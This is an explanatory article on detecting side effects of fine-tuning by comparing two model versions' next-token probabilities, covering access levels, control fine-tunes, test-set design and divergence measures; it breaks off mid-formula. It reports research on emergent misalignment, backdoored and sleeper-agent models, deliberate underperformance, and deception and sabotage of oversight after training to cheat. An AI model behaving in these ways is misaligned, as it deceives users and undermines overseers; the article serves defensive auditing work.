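# Comparing the token probabilities of two model versions to find side effects of fine-tuning

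## Next-token probabilities, fine-tuning and its side effects

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes a probability for every unit of text that could come next. After a model's first, general training, developers usually fine-tune it before releasing it. They train it further on a smaller, more specific body of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or write better code. Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, sometimes in contexts the developers never considered. One way to look for such changes is to give the same text to the model from before fine-tuning (the original model) and the one from after (the updated model), and compare their probabilities at each position.

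### From text to probabilities

Models process text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can read and produce, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Take the sentence "When you are ill, see a doctor." Given the text up to "see a", the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

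$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is zero for a token that is certain and more negative for less probable tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so two models can have different logits and behave identically. Their log-probabilities, however, differ only when their probabilities differ.

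The table shows invented numbers for an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens. Fine-tuning has raised one logit, that of "psychic", from 0 to 2.

| Next token | Logit, original | Probability | Log-probability | Logit, updated | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 6 | 84.2% | −0.17 | 6 | 83.1% | −0.19 |
| nurse | 4 | 11.4% | −2.17 | 4 | 11.2% | −2.19 |
| friend | 3 | 4.2% | −3.17 | 3 | 4.1% | −3.19 |
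| psychic | 0 | 0.2% | −6.17 | 2 | 1.5% | −4.19 |

To generate text, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy generation always picks the most probable token, so both models produce "doctor". Sampled generation draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Most systems let the user set a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. The original model produces "psychic" about once in 480 draws at temperature 1, but only about once in 166,000 at temperature 0.5, so unlikely tokens almost never appear in text sampled at a low temperature.

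Perplexity summarizes a model's probabilities for a text in one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the text, and a lower value means that the text was more probable under the model. Suppose both models give "see" a probability of 25% and "a" a probability of 80%. Over the three tokens "see a doctor", the original model then has a perplexity of 1.81 and the updated model 1.82. Perplexity barely changes even though the probability of "psychic" has grown sevenfold, because it is calculated only from the tokens in the text and averages over them.

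A top-k list contains the k most probable next tokens, usually with their log-probabilities. With k = 3, both models list "doctor", "nurse" and "friend" in that order, and the token whose probability changed most is missing from both lists.

### Kinds of fine-tuning, and what counts as a side effect

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with written answers, and raises the probability of each answer token given everything before it. In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

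Each of these can update all of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or only some small matrices added alongside them. The second technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), uses fewer computing resources and tends to change a model less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the weights of a model with half a billion parameters moved in 16 training steps. The distance was about 0.0000001 with LoRA and 0.00013 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA updates were also harder to detect with every method the paper tested.

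A side effect is a change in behaviour that the fine-tuning caused but was not meant to cause. An auditor therefore needs to know what the fine-tuning was for, and to show that the training caused the change, rather than a new system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) or a different server. A side effect need not be harmful. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, include shifts in style, coherence and persona-like traits among the broader changes that an intervention can cause. If fine-tuning a model to write database queries also makes its answers to medical questions curt, the curtness is a side effect even if no one objects to it.

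### Emergent misalignment

The best-known harmful side effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

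In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They generated incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Every set of incorrect advice had an effect of this kind, but the matching sets of correct advice and secure code did not, which rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than blatantly wrong advice, and it is harder to spot by skimming the training data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect, although a score contains far less information than a written answer.

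The rates vary widely. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose on all six of its benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and 13.4 on the paper's own alignment benchmark. It also cites an earlier result of 0% for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four model families it examined, two from OpenAI and two Qwen models much larger than Qwen3-32B.

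Diluting the bad data with ordinary data lowers the rate sharply. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data for each of six models was ordinary chat and the other half was risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Only one of the six showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18% give or take 8 points. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, bad medical advice made up only 5% of the data for a small Llama model, and about 1 in 10,000 of its answers to a question about an unhappy marriage was harmful. A language model judged the answers, and some that it counted as harmful were fairly mild, such as advice to file for divorce without trying to repair the marriage. A stricter judge would change the figure, but one should expect a low rate in practice, because a data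 set is more likely to contain some bad examples than to consist of them.

Researchers also use models like these to test audit methods. They deliberately train a model, called a model organism, to have a known unusual behaviour, then check whether a method finds it. One common type is the sleeper agent, which behaves like a normal chat model until a trigger appears in the prompt. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing contest in which the auditors had to identify the two models in a group of five that underperformed on purpose. They classified only one of the five correctly. A method can also look better on model organisms than it really is. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, so in their own tests they mixed the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much general text.

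### Why benchmarks and samples miss side effects

Pope and colleagues regard fixed benchmarks as poorly suited to finding unexpected changes, because a fixed set of test items measures only what its makers thought of. For example, in the OpenAI experiments, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment but did show more deception and more sabotage of oversight. An auditor who used only the questions about broad misalignment would have missed these changes.

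Even a well-chosen question can also miss a side effect if it is asked in the wrong context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, appeared aligned under the standard evaluation at every proportion of insecure code. When the same kind of evaluation began with a system prompt about coding, the model gave misaligned answers, and it did so more often as the share of insecure code grew.

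Even in a setting where a harmful behaviour can occur, an auditor can miss it if it is rare and the sample is small. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* took 30 samples for each of eight questions, or 240 answers per model. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, the chance that 240 answers include at least one is about 2.4%. An auditor would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one, and a person or an automated grader would have to judge them all.

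Probabilities avoid part of this problem, because a sampled token shows only which token came up, while the distribution gives the probability of every token. In the table above, 20 samples from the updated model would include no "psychic" about 74% of the time. Running each model once on the text gives the rise of 2 in that token's logit directly, apart from a little computational noise. The change can also appear on text far from the subject of the training. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on documents about baking, which may assign a higher probability to "cake" in contexts that have nothing to do with food.

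Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by briefly fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They then compared three ways of telling altered from unaltered versions, scoring each by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The log-probabilities of a single output token scored 0.915, accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and a statistical comparison of sampled answers scored 0.670. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so it is uncertain whether log-probabilities are more accurate than the algebra questions. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with log-probabilities, compared with $146 with sampled answers and $332 with the algebra questions. The log-probability test can detect a change, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new server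 software or identify which behaviour changed.

Comparing only the first token of an answer can miss differences between two models. Pope and colleagues point out that the models can agree on the opening "Yes" but diverge in how they then justify or hedge it. An audit for side effects therefore has to compare many token positions.

### Four levels of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access to both versions, and the less accessible of the two sets the limit.

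An auditor who has access only to a model's text can send prompts, then collect and count the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how an ordinary customer of an API (the interface through which programs use a hosted model) can use the first token of the answers to test whether the model has changed. Pope and colleagues, who also work from text, have a language model describe how two sets of answers differ, then test the description on held-out answers. Neither method can detect behaviour too rare to appear in the samples.

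Top-k log-probabilities add measured values for the k most likely tokens. APIs commonly return them for tokens the model generates, not for text the user supplies, so an auditor comparing two models on a given text may have to send each prefix of the text as a separate request and ask for one token of output. A token missing from the list cannot have a higher log-probability than the lowest one listed, and Chauvin and colleagues use that lowest value for missing tokens.

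Full logits cover the entire vocabulary, including the improbable tokens where early traces of a side effect may appear. The method of Kocher and colleagues needs only these logits, provided the two models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In practice, getting full logits usually requires access to the weights, because hosted services return values for only a short list of tokens.

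An auditor who has the weights can do all of this on hardware they control. They can also train the models further, for instance to make a control fine-tune (a second fine-tune similar in method and size but without the suspect data), and compare the models' internal activations.

Many hosted models do not return log-probabilities. In their 2025 survey of OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers, Chauvin and colleagues received them from 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that answered. Those endpoints returned lists of 5 to 20 tokens and included every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

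OpenAI's newest models have since become less open in this respect. The *Changelog* (2026) lists log-probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support. According to *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities whenever a model's reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering) is set to anything but "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, though log-probabilities obtained with reasoning off describe the model only in that state. The changelog's entry for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, does not make clear whether the model supports log-probabilities.

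Documentation is not always reliable either. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that with reasoning off, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave server errors when asked for two or more alternatives. One user later got a list of 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the smaller version of that model still failed. Before choosing any test text, an auditor can send a trial request to both model versions, with the exact settings the audit will use, to check whether they return the log-probabilities it needs.

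## Choosing the reference model and the test text

Once an auditor knows that both versions return the values needed for the audit, they must choose, before measuring anything, which earlier version to treat as the original model and which text to run through both models.

### The version to compare against

The best reference is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from immediately before the fine-tune being audited. If the rest of the set-up is the same, any difference in token probabilities comes from that fine-tune. With LoRA, the auditor can often recover this reference by running the updated model without its added matrices.

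The previous public release is usually easier to get, but the developer may have trained the model in several stages since then. For a given token in a given context, the change in log-probability between the two releases is the sum of the changes from each stage. If one stage raised the log-probability of "psychic" by 2 and the next lowered it by 2, comparing the releases would show no change. If the comparison showed a rise, the auditor couldn't tell which stage caused it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the preview and stable releases of a Gemini model and found undocumented differences. Such findings help customers who are about to switch versions, but an outsider cannot trace them to a training step.

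### A control fine-tune

Even with the right checkpoint, a comparison can mix the effects of the data's content with other changes from fine-tuning that have little to do with that content. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* also tested two text-comparison methods on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods missed the assumption and instead found a general loss of quality, with shorter, less detailed answers, some of them repetitive or incomplete.

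A control fine-tune of the original model, without the suspect data, separates the two kinds of effect. The auditor subtracts the control's change from the updated model's change:

$$(\log p_{\text{updated}} - \log p_{\text{original}}) - (\log p_{\text{control}} - \log p_{\text{original}}) = \log p_{\text{updated}} - \log p_{\text{control}}$$

The original model cancels out, so the auditor can directly compare the log-probabilities of the updated model and the control. In the invented example above, fine-tuning raised the log-probability of "psychic" by 1.98. If it rises by 0.40 in a control, the suspect data account for 1.58 and fine-tuning in general for 0.40. This assumes that the two effects add, which is only approximately true for a neural network. The auditor should keep both numbers, because the 0.40 is also a side effect if nobody intended it, and the subtracted figure omits it.

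There are two ways to build the control. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in models that operate software tools, removed the poisoned half of the training data and kept the rest of the recipe. A model trained on half the data may also train for fewer steps, so the paper repeated its comparison at equal numbers of steps. Even then, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the original model's weights than the control's had.

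In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B, then trained each control on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weights for words that the model has learned to respond to. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which has no backdoor. The method had found a word that was in both models' training data. Some refusal words that seemed to expose another backdoor failed the same check. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier evaluation of such methods against controls of this kind, so some published successes may also be detections of fine-tuning in general.

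If the auditor suspects the answers, replacing them is better than removing whole examples, which also removes the prompts. With either design, a second control trained with a different random seed would give somewhat different numbers. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which describes an audit for poisoned training data, repeated its tests with two larger sets of harmless training data and trained three matched clean models for each set. Training a control requires the original weights and the training recipe, so outside auditors often have to do without one.

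### What has to match

The two models should differ only in their weights and run under identical conditions. They need the same tokenizer, because their probabilities can be compared position by position only if both models receive the same tokens at the same positions. The auditor can check this by running the test text through both tokenizers and comparing the output.

The two model versions also need the same chat template, the set of markers that software places around the system prompt and each turn of a conversation. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared four versions of a diffusion language model, a type that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The template determined which versions had lower perplexity, measured in a form suited to such models. On prompts in one template, the two versions trained with that template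 had perplexities of about 5, and the other two had 11.5 and 13.1. On prompts in a second template, the first two had about 12 and the others between 9 and 10.

If the developer changed the template or the system prompt along with the weights, the auditor should run both models with the old settings and again with the new ones. A side effect may also appear only with certain system prompts, as with the models that gave misaligned answers only after a system prompt about coding.

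Numerical precision and serving software can affect the comparison because computers round numbers, and different software rounds at different points in the calculation. *ParaTTT* (2026) ran Gated DeltaNet, a type of language model, both in chunks and token by token, which are two ways of computing the same function. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the two runs agreed on the most probable token at only 99.0% to 99.3% of positions. Over 30,000 positions, that would produce 210 to 300 flips (positions where the top token differs) without any change to the weights. Both models should run at the same precision, on the same software version and the same kind of hardware. Repeated runs can measure the remaining noise.

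When the tokenizers differ, the auditor can still compare the probabilities of whole strings. Suppose the original model gives the single token "psychic" a probability of 0.2%, while the updated model splits the word into "psych", with a probability of 3%, and "ic", with a probability of 50% after "psych". The updated model's probability for the word is 3% × 50%, or 1.5%. For longer passages, the auditor can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens and divide by the number of characters. Ordinary perplexity isn't comparable between the models because it averages over tokens, and the two models divide the text into different numbers of them. Kocher and colleagues point to a technique that could collect logits from two models with different tokenizers in parallel, but the auditor would still have to match up the tokens, which isn't necessary when comparing generated answers.

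### Fixed text and generated text

In fixed-text scoring, the auditor runs both models on the same text and compares their token probabilities at each position. One pass through each model covers every position. Neither model generates text, so the context is always identical and a difference at one position cannot come from something the models wrote earlier. The comparison can reveal different things depending on who wrote the text.

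Text from a general corpus is useful for finding broad shifts that the auditor has no reason to expect. Kocher and colleagues mostly use FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, though they found that multilingual text revealed a trained bias about answers in Spanish. Web pages contain few conversations with an assistant, so they reveal less about how a model answers users.

Answers written by the original model show what the updated model has become less likely to say. If the original sent ill people to a doctor, a fall in the probability of "doctor" will show up there, along with any token that has become more likely in its place. However, these answers won't show bad advice that the updated model would give after opening with a different sentence, because they contain only what the original model wrote.

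Answers written by the updated model do reach that point, and tokens there to which the original model assigns low probability mark the new behaviour. However, a sample of these answers may not include a rare behaviour, and it is less useful for finding things the model has stopped doing.

A model tends to give high probabilities to its own text, so the auditor should score both models' answers with both models. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) selects examples for transferring what a fine-tuned model has learned to another model. It collects one answer to each prompt from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model, but computes the perplexity of both answers only under the fine-tuned model. It selects prompts for which the fine-tuned model's answer has a perplexity below 1.5 and the base model's answer has a perplexity of 1.5 or more. A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of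 67% per token. An auditor also needs the original model's scores, because an answer that is improbable under both models may just be unusual.

The auditor can instead let each model write its own answers and compare those. Small changes can then build up over an answer, as they do for real users, but after the first differing token the auditor can no longer match the two texts position by position. Pope and colleagues give both models the same prompts and sampling settings. Their prompts come from three collections, including 1,000 persona statements in each of 135 categories and 23,679 prompts designed to bring out stereotypes. Their method correctly found no difference when the prompts were unrelated to the change, so a narrow set of prompts can miss a real side effect. Fixed-text scoring takes less computation, so the auditor can use it first to check a wide range of text, then use generated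 answers to see how a shift affects what users read.

### A four-part test set

The test text should cover four areas. The table uses the earlier example of a model fine-tuned to write database queries.

| Part of the test set | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning task | New requests for database queries | The intended change and its size |
| Closely related tasks | Python scripts, spreadsheet formulas, questions about databases | Training that has spread too far |
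| Unrelated text | Web pages, recipes, medical questions | Changes that nobody thought to look for |
| Safety-relevant requests | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Changes in what the model refuses |

The first part helps the auditor judge how large a shift is. For example, a shift on recipes means more if it is half as large as the shift on database queries than if it is a thousandth as large.

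Safety-relevant requests belong in the test set even when the training data are harmless. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activations on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on benign instructions. Fine-tuning had increased the models' tendency to comply, but harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separable in the activations, so the models could apparently still tell them apart. Including harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones lets the auditor check whether the model has become more willing to answer all requests or only harmful ones.

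### Why related text matters

One reason to test closely related text comes from research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact while leaving others alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records for testing edits that insert false facts. For each edit, CounterFact includes prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still correct. If an edit makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, for example, the model should still place other Paris sights in Paris. The Neighborhood Score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

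Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that this test was too easy. After they edited the small model GPT-2-medium to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They then repeated the test with the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt. The table gives their scores for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, unedited and after each of three kinds of edit. ROME and MEMIT are specialized editing methods, and FT-L is fine-tuning restricted to small changes in one layer.

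| Version of GPT-J | Score on the original test | Score with the edit stated first | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The added sentence lowers even the unedited model's score, so that model serves as a control. Subtracting its drop from each edited model's drop leaves 0.05 for FT-L, 0.22 for MEMIT and 0.26 for ROME, although FT-L and ROME had the same score on the original test. An audit should likewise include prompts that mention the subject of the fine-tuning and then ask about something closely related.

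Another weakness of the Neighborhood Score is that it considers only two possible answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that the Louvre edit also raised the logits of related words such as "Vatican", so they added a measure that covers the whole next-token distribution.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* for comparing the edited model with the original instead of with an answer key. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct several times, each time with a weaker constraint to protect other knowledge, and then asked unrelated factual questions from the ZsRE data set. Between the strongest and the weakest constraint, the share of answer tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 39.4% to 42.9%, while the share of questions on which its top token matched the original model's fell from 82.6% to 29.4%.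 The original model's own answers had agreed with the answer key on only about a third of the questions, so the key was a poor guide to that model's behaviour. An auditor who doesn't need an answer key can use any text, which makes it much easier to assemble a large and varied test set.

### Why unrelated text matters

It is less obvious why fine-tuning should affect text unrelated to the training data. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. A model's weights define a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. For a model with a single output, each input has a gradient, the direction in which a small movement of the weights changes the output most. Fine-tuning on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely along combinations of those examples' gradients. The outputs for other inputs will also change if they are sensitive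 to movement in those directions.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model. Let $r$ be the total error on the fine-tuning examples before training. If moving the weights by one unit changes the outputs on those examples by at most $\sigma$, training has to move the weights by at least $r/\sigma$ to remove the error. Let $\gamma$ be the overlap, defined so that moving the weights by one unit in any of the fine-tuning directions changes the outputs on the other inputs by at least $\gamma$ (as a root mean square). Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in those outputs, so

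$$\text{spillover} \geq \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma r}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Their main theorem extends this to non-linear models, with an unspecified constant in place of the ½. It rests on several assumptions:

- Training uses gradient descent on the squared error, with small enough steps, and converges.
- The fine-tuning examples are very few compared with the number of weights, and no example's gradient is a combination of the others'.
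- The gradients change smoothly as the weights move, and the initial error is small enough for the weights to stay close to their starting point, where the model behaves almost like a linear one.

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, a different loss, and often on thousands of examples. The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the direction to which the other inputs are least sensitive.

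Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and on a small network with one attention layer. They drew inputs from two populations, fine-tuned on 32 examples from one and measured the change in outputs on the other. Each population varied mainly along six directions. The average change in the linear model was 0.0026 when the populations shared none of these directions and 0.1555 when they shared all six. In the attention network, the corresponding changes were 0.0062 and 0.1493. A penalty on moving the weights kept them closer to their starting values but did not eliminate the change in outputs on the other population.

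In another experiment, spillover grew as the second population moved further from the fine-tuning examples. This is weaker evidence that distance offers no protection, because the experiment increased distance by making the inputs larger, and larger inputs produce larger changes in a linear model's output anyway.

Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming their explanation for real language models will take more detailed experiments. If it holds, an auditor cannot assume that unrelated text is unaffected just because the weights barely changed or the subject is far from the training data. Spillover may be negligible where the overlap is close to zero, but an auditor will rarely know the overlap in advance and so has to test a wide range of text.

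### How much to store

Before running the comparison, the auditor has to decide how much of each distribution to keep. Kocher and colleagues suggest 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each, which makes 30,000 positions. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 4 bytes per logit, the full logits of one model take up

$$1{,}000 \times 30 \times 200{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 24 \text{ GB}$$

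A list of the top 100 tokens at each position, with 4 bytes for each token's ID and 4 for its log-probability, takes up 24 MB. If each of the four parts of the test set has 1,000 texts of 500 tokens, there are 2 million positions, and each model needs 1.6 TB for the full logits or 1.6 GB for the top-100 lists. Storing the logits in bf16 would halve their size, but it would also round any logit between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125, which could hide a small shift.

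Top-k lists save space but leave out improbable tokens like "psychic". An auditor who has both sets of weights can avoid this by running the models side by side and subtracting the full log-probabilities in memory. The auditor then only needs to save the 100 largest rises and the 100 largest falls at each position, with both models' values for each token. That takes 72 MB for 30,000 positions and 4.8 GB for 2 million. The auditor has to calculate any statistic over the whole vocabulary during the same run, because the other values aren't saved.

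## Measuring the difference between two token distributions

Running both models on the test text produces two next-token distributions at every position, and the auditor has to reduce each pair to a few numbers. Some measures use only how each model ranks the tokens and others use the probabilities, so one can show no change where another shows a large one. The table shows an invented example of one position, with a vocabulary of five tokens.

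| Token | Original | Updated | Change (points) | Updated ÷ original | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | −5 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| B | 30% | 35% | +5 | 1.17 | +0.15 |
| C | 15% | 10% | −5 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| D | 4% | 2% | −2 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| E | 1% | 8% | +7 | 8.00 | +2.08 |

A, B and C are the three most probable tokens in both models, in the same order, but E has become eight times as likely. If E is the first word of a harmful answer, this increase is the change the auditor most needs to find.

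In the formulas below, $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the original model and $q_i$ is its probability in the updated model. Each measure except the flip rate describes a single position, and auditors usually average it over the whole text.

### Measures based on rank

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most probable token. The remaining positions are flips. Over $T$ positions,

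$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the top tokens differ and 0 if they match. A flip is easy to interpret, because greedy generation would write a different token there. The example has no flip. A flip also depends heavily on the margin, the gap between the two most probable tokens. If they have probabilities of 40.1% and 40.0%, a trivial change can swap them, whereas a token can fall from 99% to 60% without causing a flip.

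The new rank of the old top token helps separate these cases. If the token has dropped to second place, the flip may have come from a near-tie. If it has dropped to fiftieth, fine-tuning has made many other tokens more likely than the original model's first choice. With a top-k list, the auditor may learn only that the rank is now greater than k.

Top-k overlap compares the sets of the k most probable tokens, $S_k$ and $S'_k$. The usual form is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either:

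$$J_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{|S_k \cup S'_k|}$$

In the example, $J_3$ is 1. The top-four sets are A, B, C, D and A, B, C, E, so $J_4$ is 3/5, or 0.6. The index ignores the order within each set, and a new token lowers it by the same amount whether its probability is 30% or 0.01%. With a large k, most of the listed tokens are so improbable that rounding errors can change their ranking.

Rank-biased overlap takes order into account. Let $A_d$ be the number of tokens that the two top-$d$ lists share, divided by $d$. The measure averages $A_d$ over all depths and gives less weight to greater depths, at a rate set by a number $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. For lists of length k, a normalized form is

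$$\text{RBO}_k = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{k} \varphi^{d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{k} \varphi^{d-1}}$$

With $\varphi$ = 0.9, the example scores 1 over three tokens and 0.955 over all five. If only A and B had swapped places, the score over five tokens would have been 0.756. Rank-biased overlap therefore suits an auditor who cares mainly about likely continuations, but the rise of E barely lowers the score.

### Logit and log-probability differences

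The most direct way to measure the size of a change is to subtract one model's logit for a token from the other's. However, a constant $c$ added to every logit cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose in the example the original model's logits are its log-probabilities plus 10, and the updated model's are its log-probabilities plus 7. The logit of E falls from 5.39 to 4.47, even though E has become eight times as likely.

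Log-probabilities don't have this problem. If $\Delta_i$ is the logit difference for token $i$, then

$$\ln q_i - \ln p_i = \Delta_i - \ln \sum_j p_j e^{\Delta_j}$$

The last term is the same for every token at a position, so logit differences and log-probability differences rank the tokens in the same order, which in the example is E, B, A, C, D. Kocher and colleagues pick out the largest logit increases at each position, so the constant doesn't affect which tokens they select. The constant does matter when an auditor compares the sizes of logit differences across positions or keeps only the positive ones. With the constants above, all five logit differences are negative, so an auditor who discarded negative values would lose E.

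A log-probability difference can also exaggerate the importance of a change. If a token's probability goes from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, its log-probability rises by 2.3, slightly more than E's, yet hardly any user will ever see that token. A plain difference in probability can instead understate a change. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) therefore used both measures to search for kinds of words that one model predicts better than another. It kept a group of words if the median difference in probability was above 0.1 or the median difference in log-probability was above 1, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7. E would pass only the log-probability threshold, while a token that rose from 30% to 45% would pass only the probability threshold.

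### KL divergence in both directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-probability differences over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in one of the models:

$$\text{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{updated}) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad \text{KL}(\text{updated}\,\|\,\text{original}) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, although individual tokens can contribute negative amounts. In the example (with rounded entries):

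| Token | Contribution to KL(original‖updated) | Contribution to KL(updated‖original) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.053 | −0.047 |
| B | −0.046 | 0.054 |
| C | 0.061 | −0.041 |
| D | 0.028 | −0.014 |
| E | −0.021 | 0.166 |
| Total | 0.074 | 0.118 |

KL(original‖updated) gives most weight to what the original model was likely to write, so it is better at finding behaviour that has disappeared. E's contribution is negative, and its rise increases the divergence only by taking probability from A, C and D. KL(updated‖original) gives more weight to what the updated model now writes, and E contributes by far the most. It is therefore the better choice for an auditor looking for new behaviour. Studies of compressed models often report the other direction because they test how well a smaller copy preserves the original's behaviour.

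KL divergence has no upper limit. If E's original probability had been one in a million instead of 1%, its contribution to KL(updated‖original) would have been 0.90 nats instead of 0.17. This makes KL sensitive to new behaviour that was very unlikely before fine-tuning, but also to errors in very small probabilities.

KL has a practical advantage for comparing whole answers because the KL divergence between two models' distributions over answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The auditor can estimate KL(updated‖original) for answers by sampling text from the updated model at temperature 1, calculating the divergence at every position and adding up the results. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute much of KL's popularity to this advantage in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*.

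### Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the example it is 0.021. The upper limit makes the measure stable but less sensitive to rare tokens. Even if E had started from a probability of zero, it would have contributed only 0.028.

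Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

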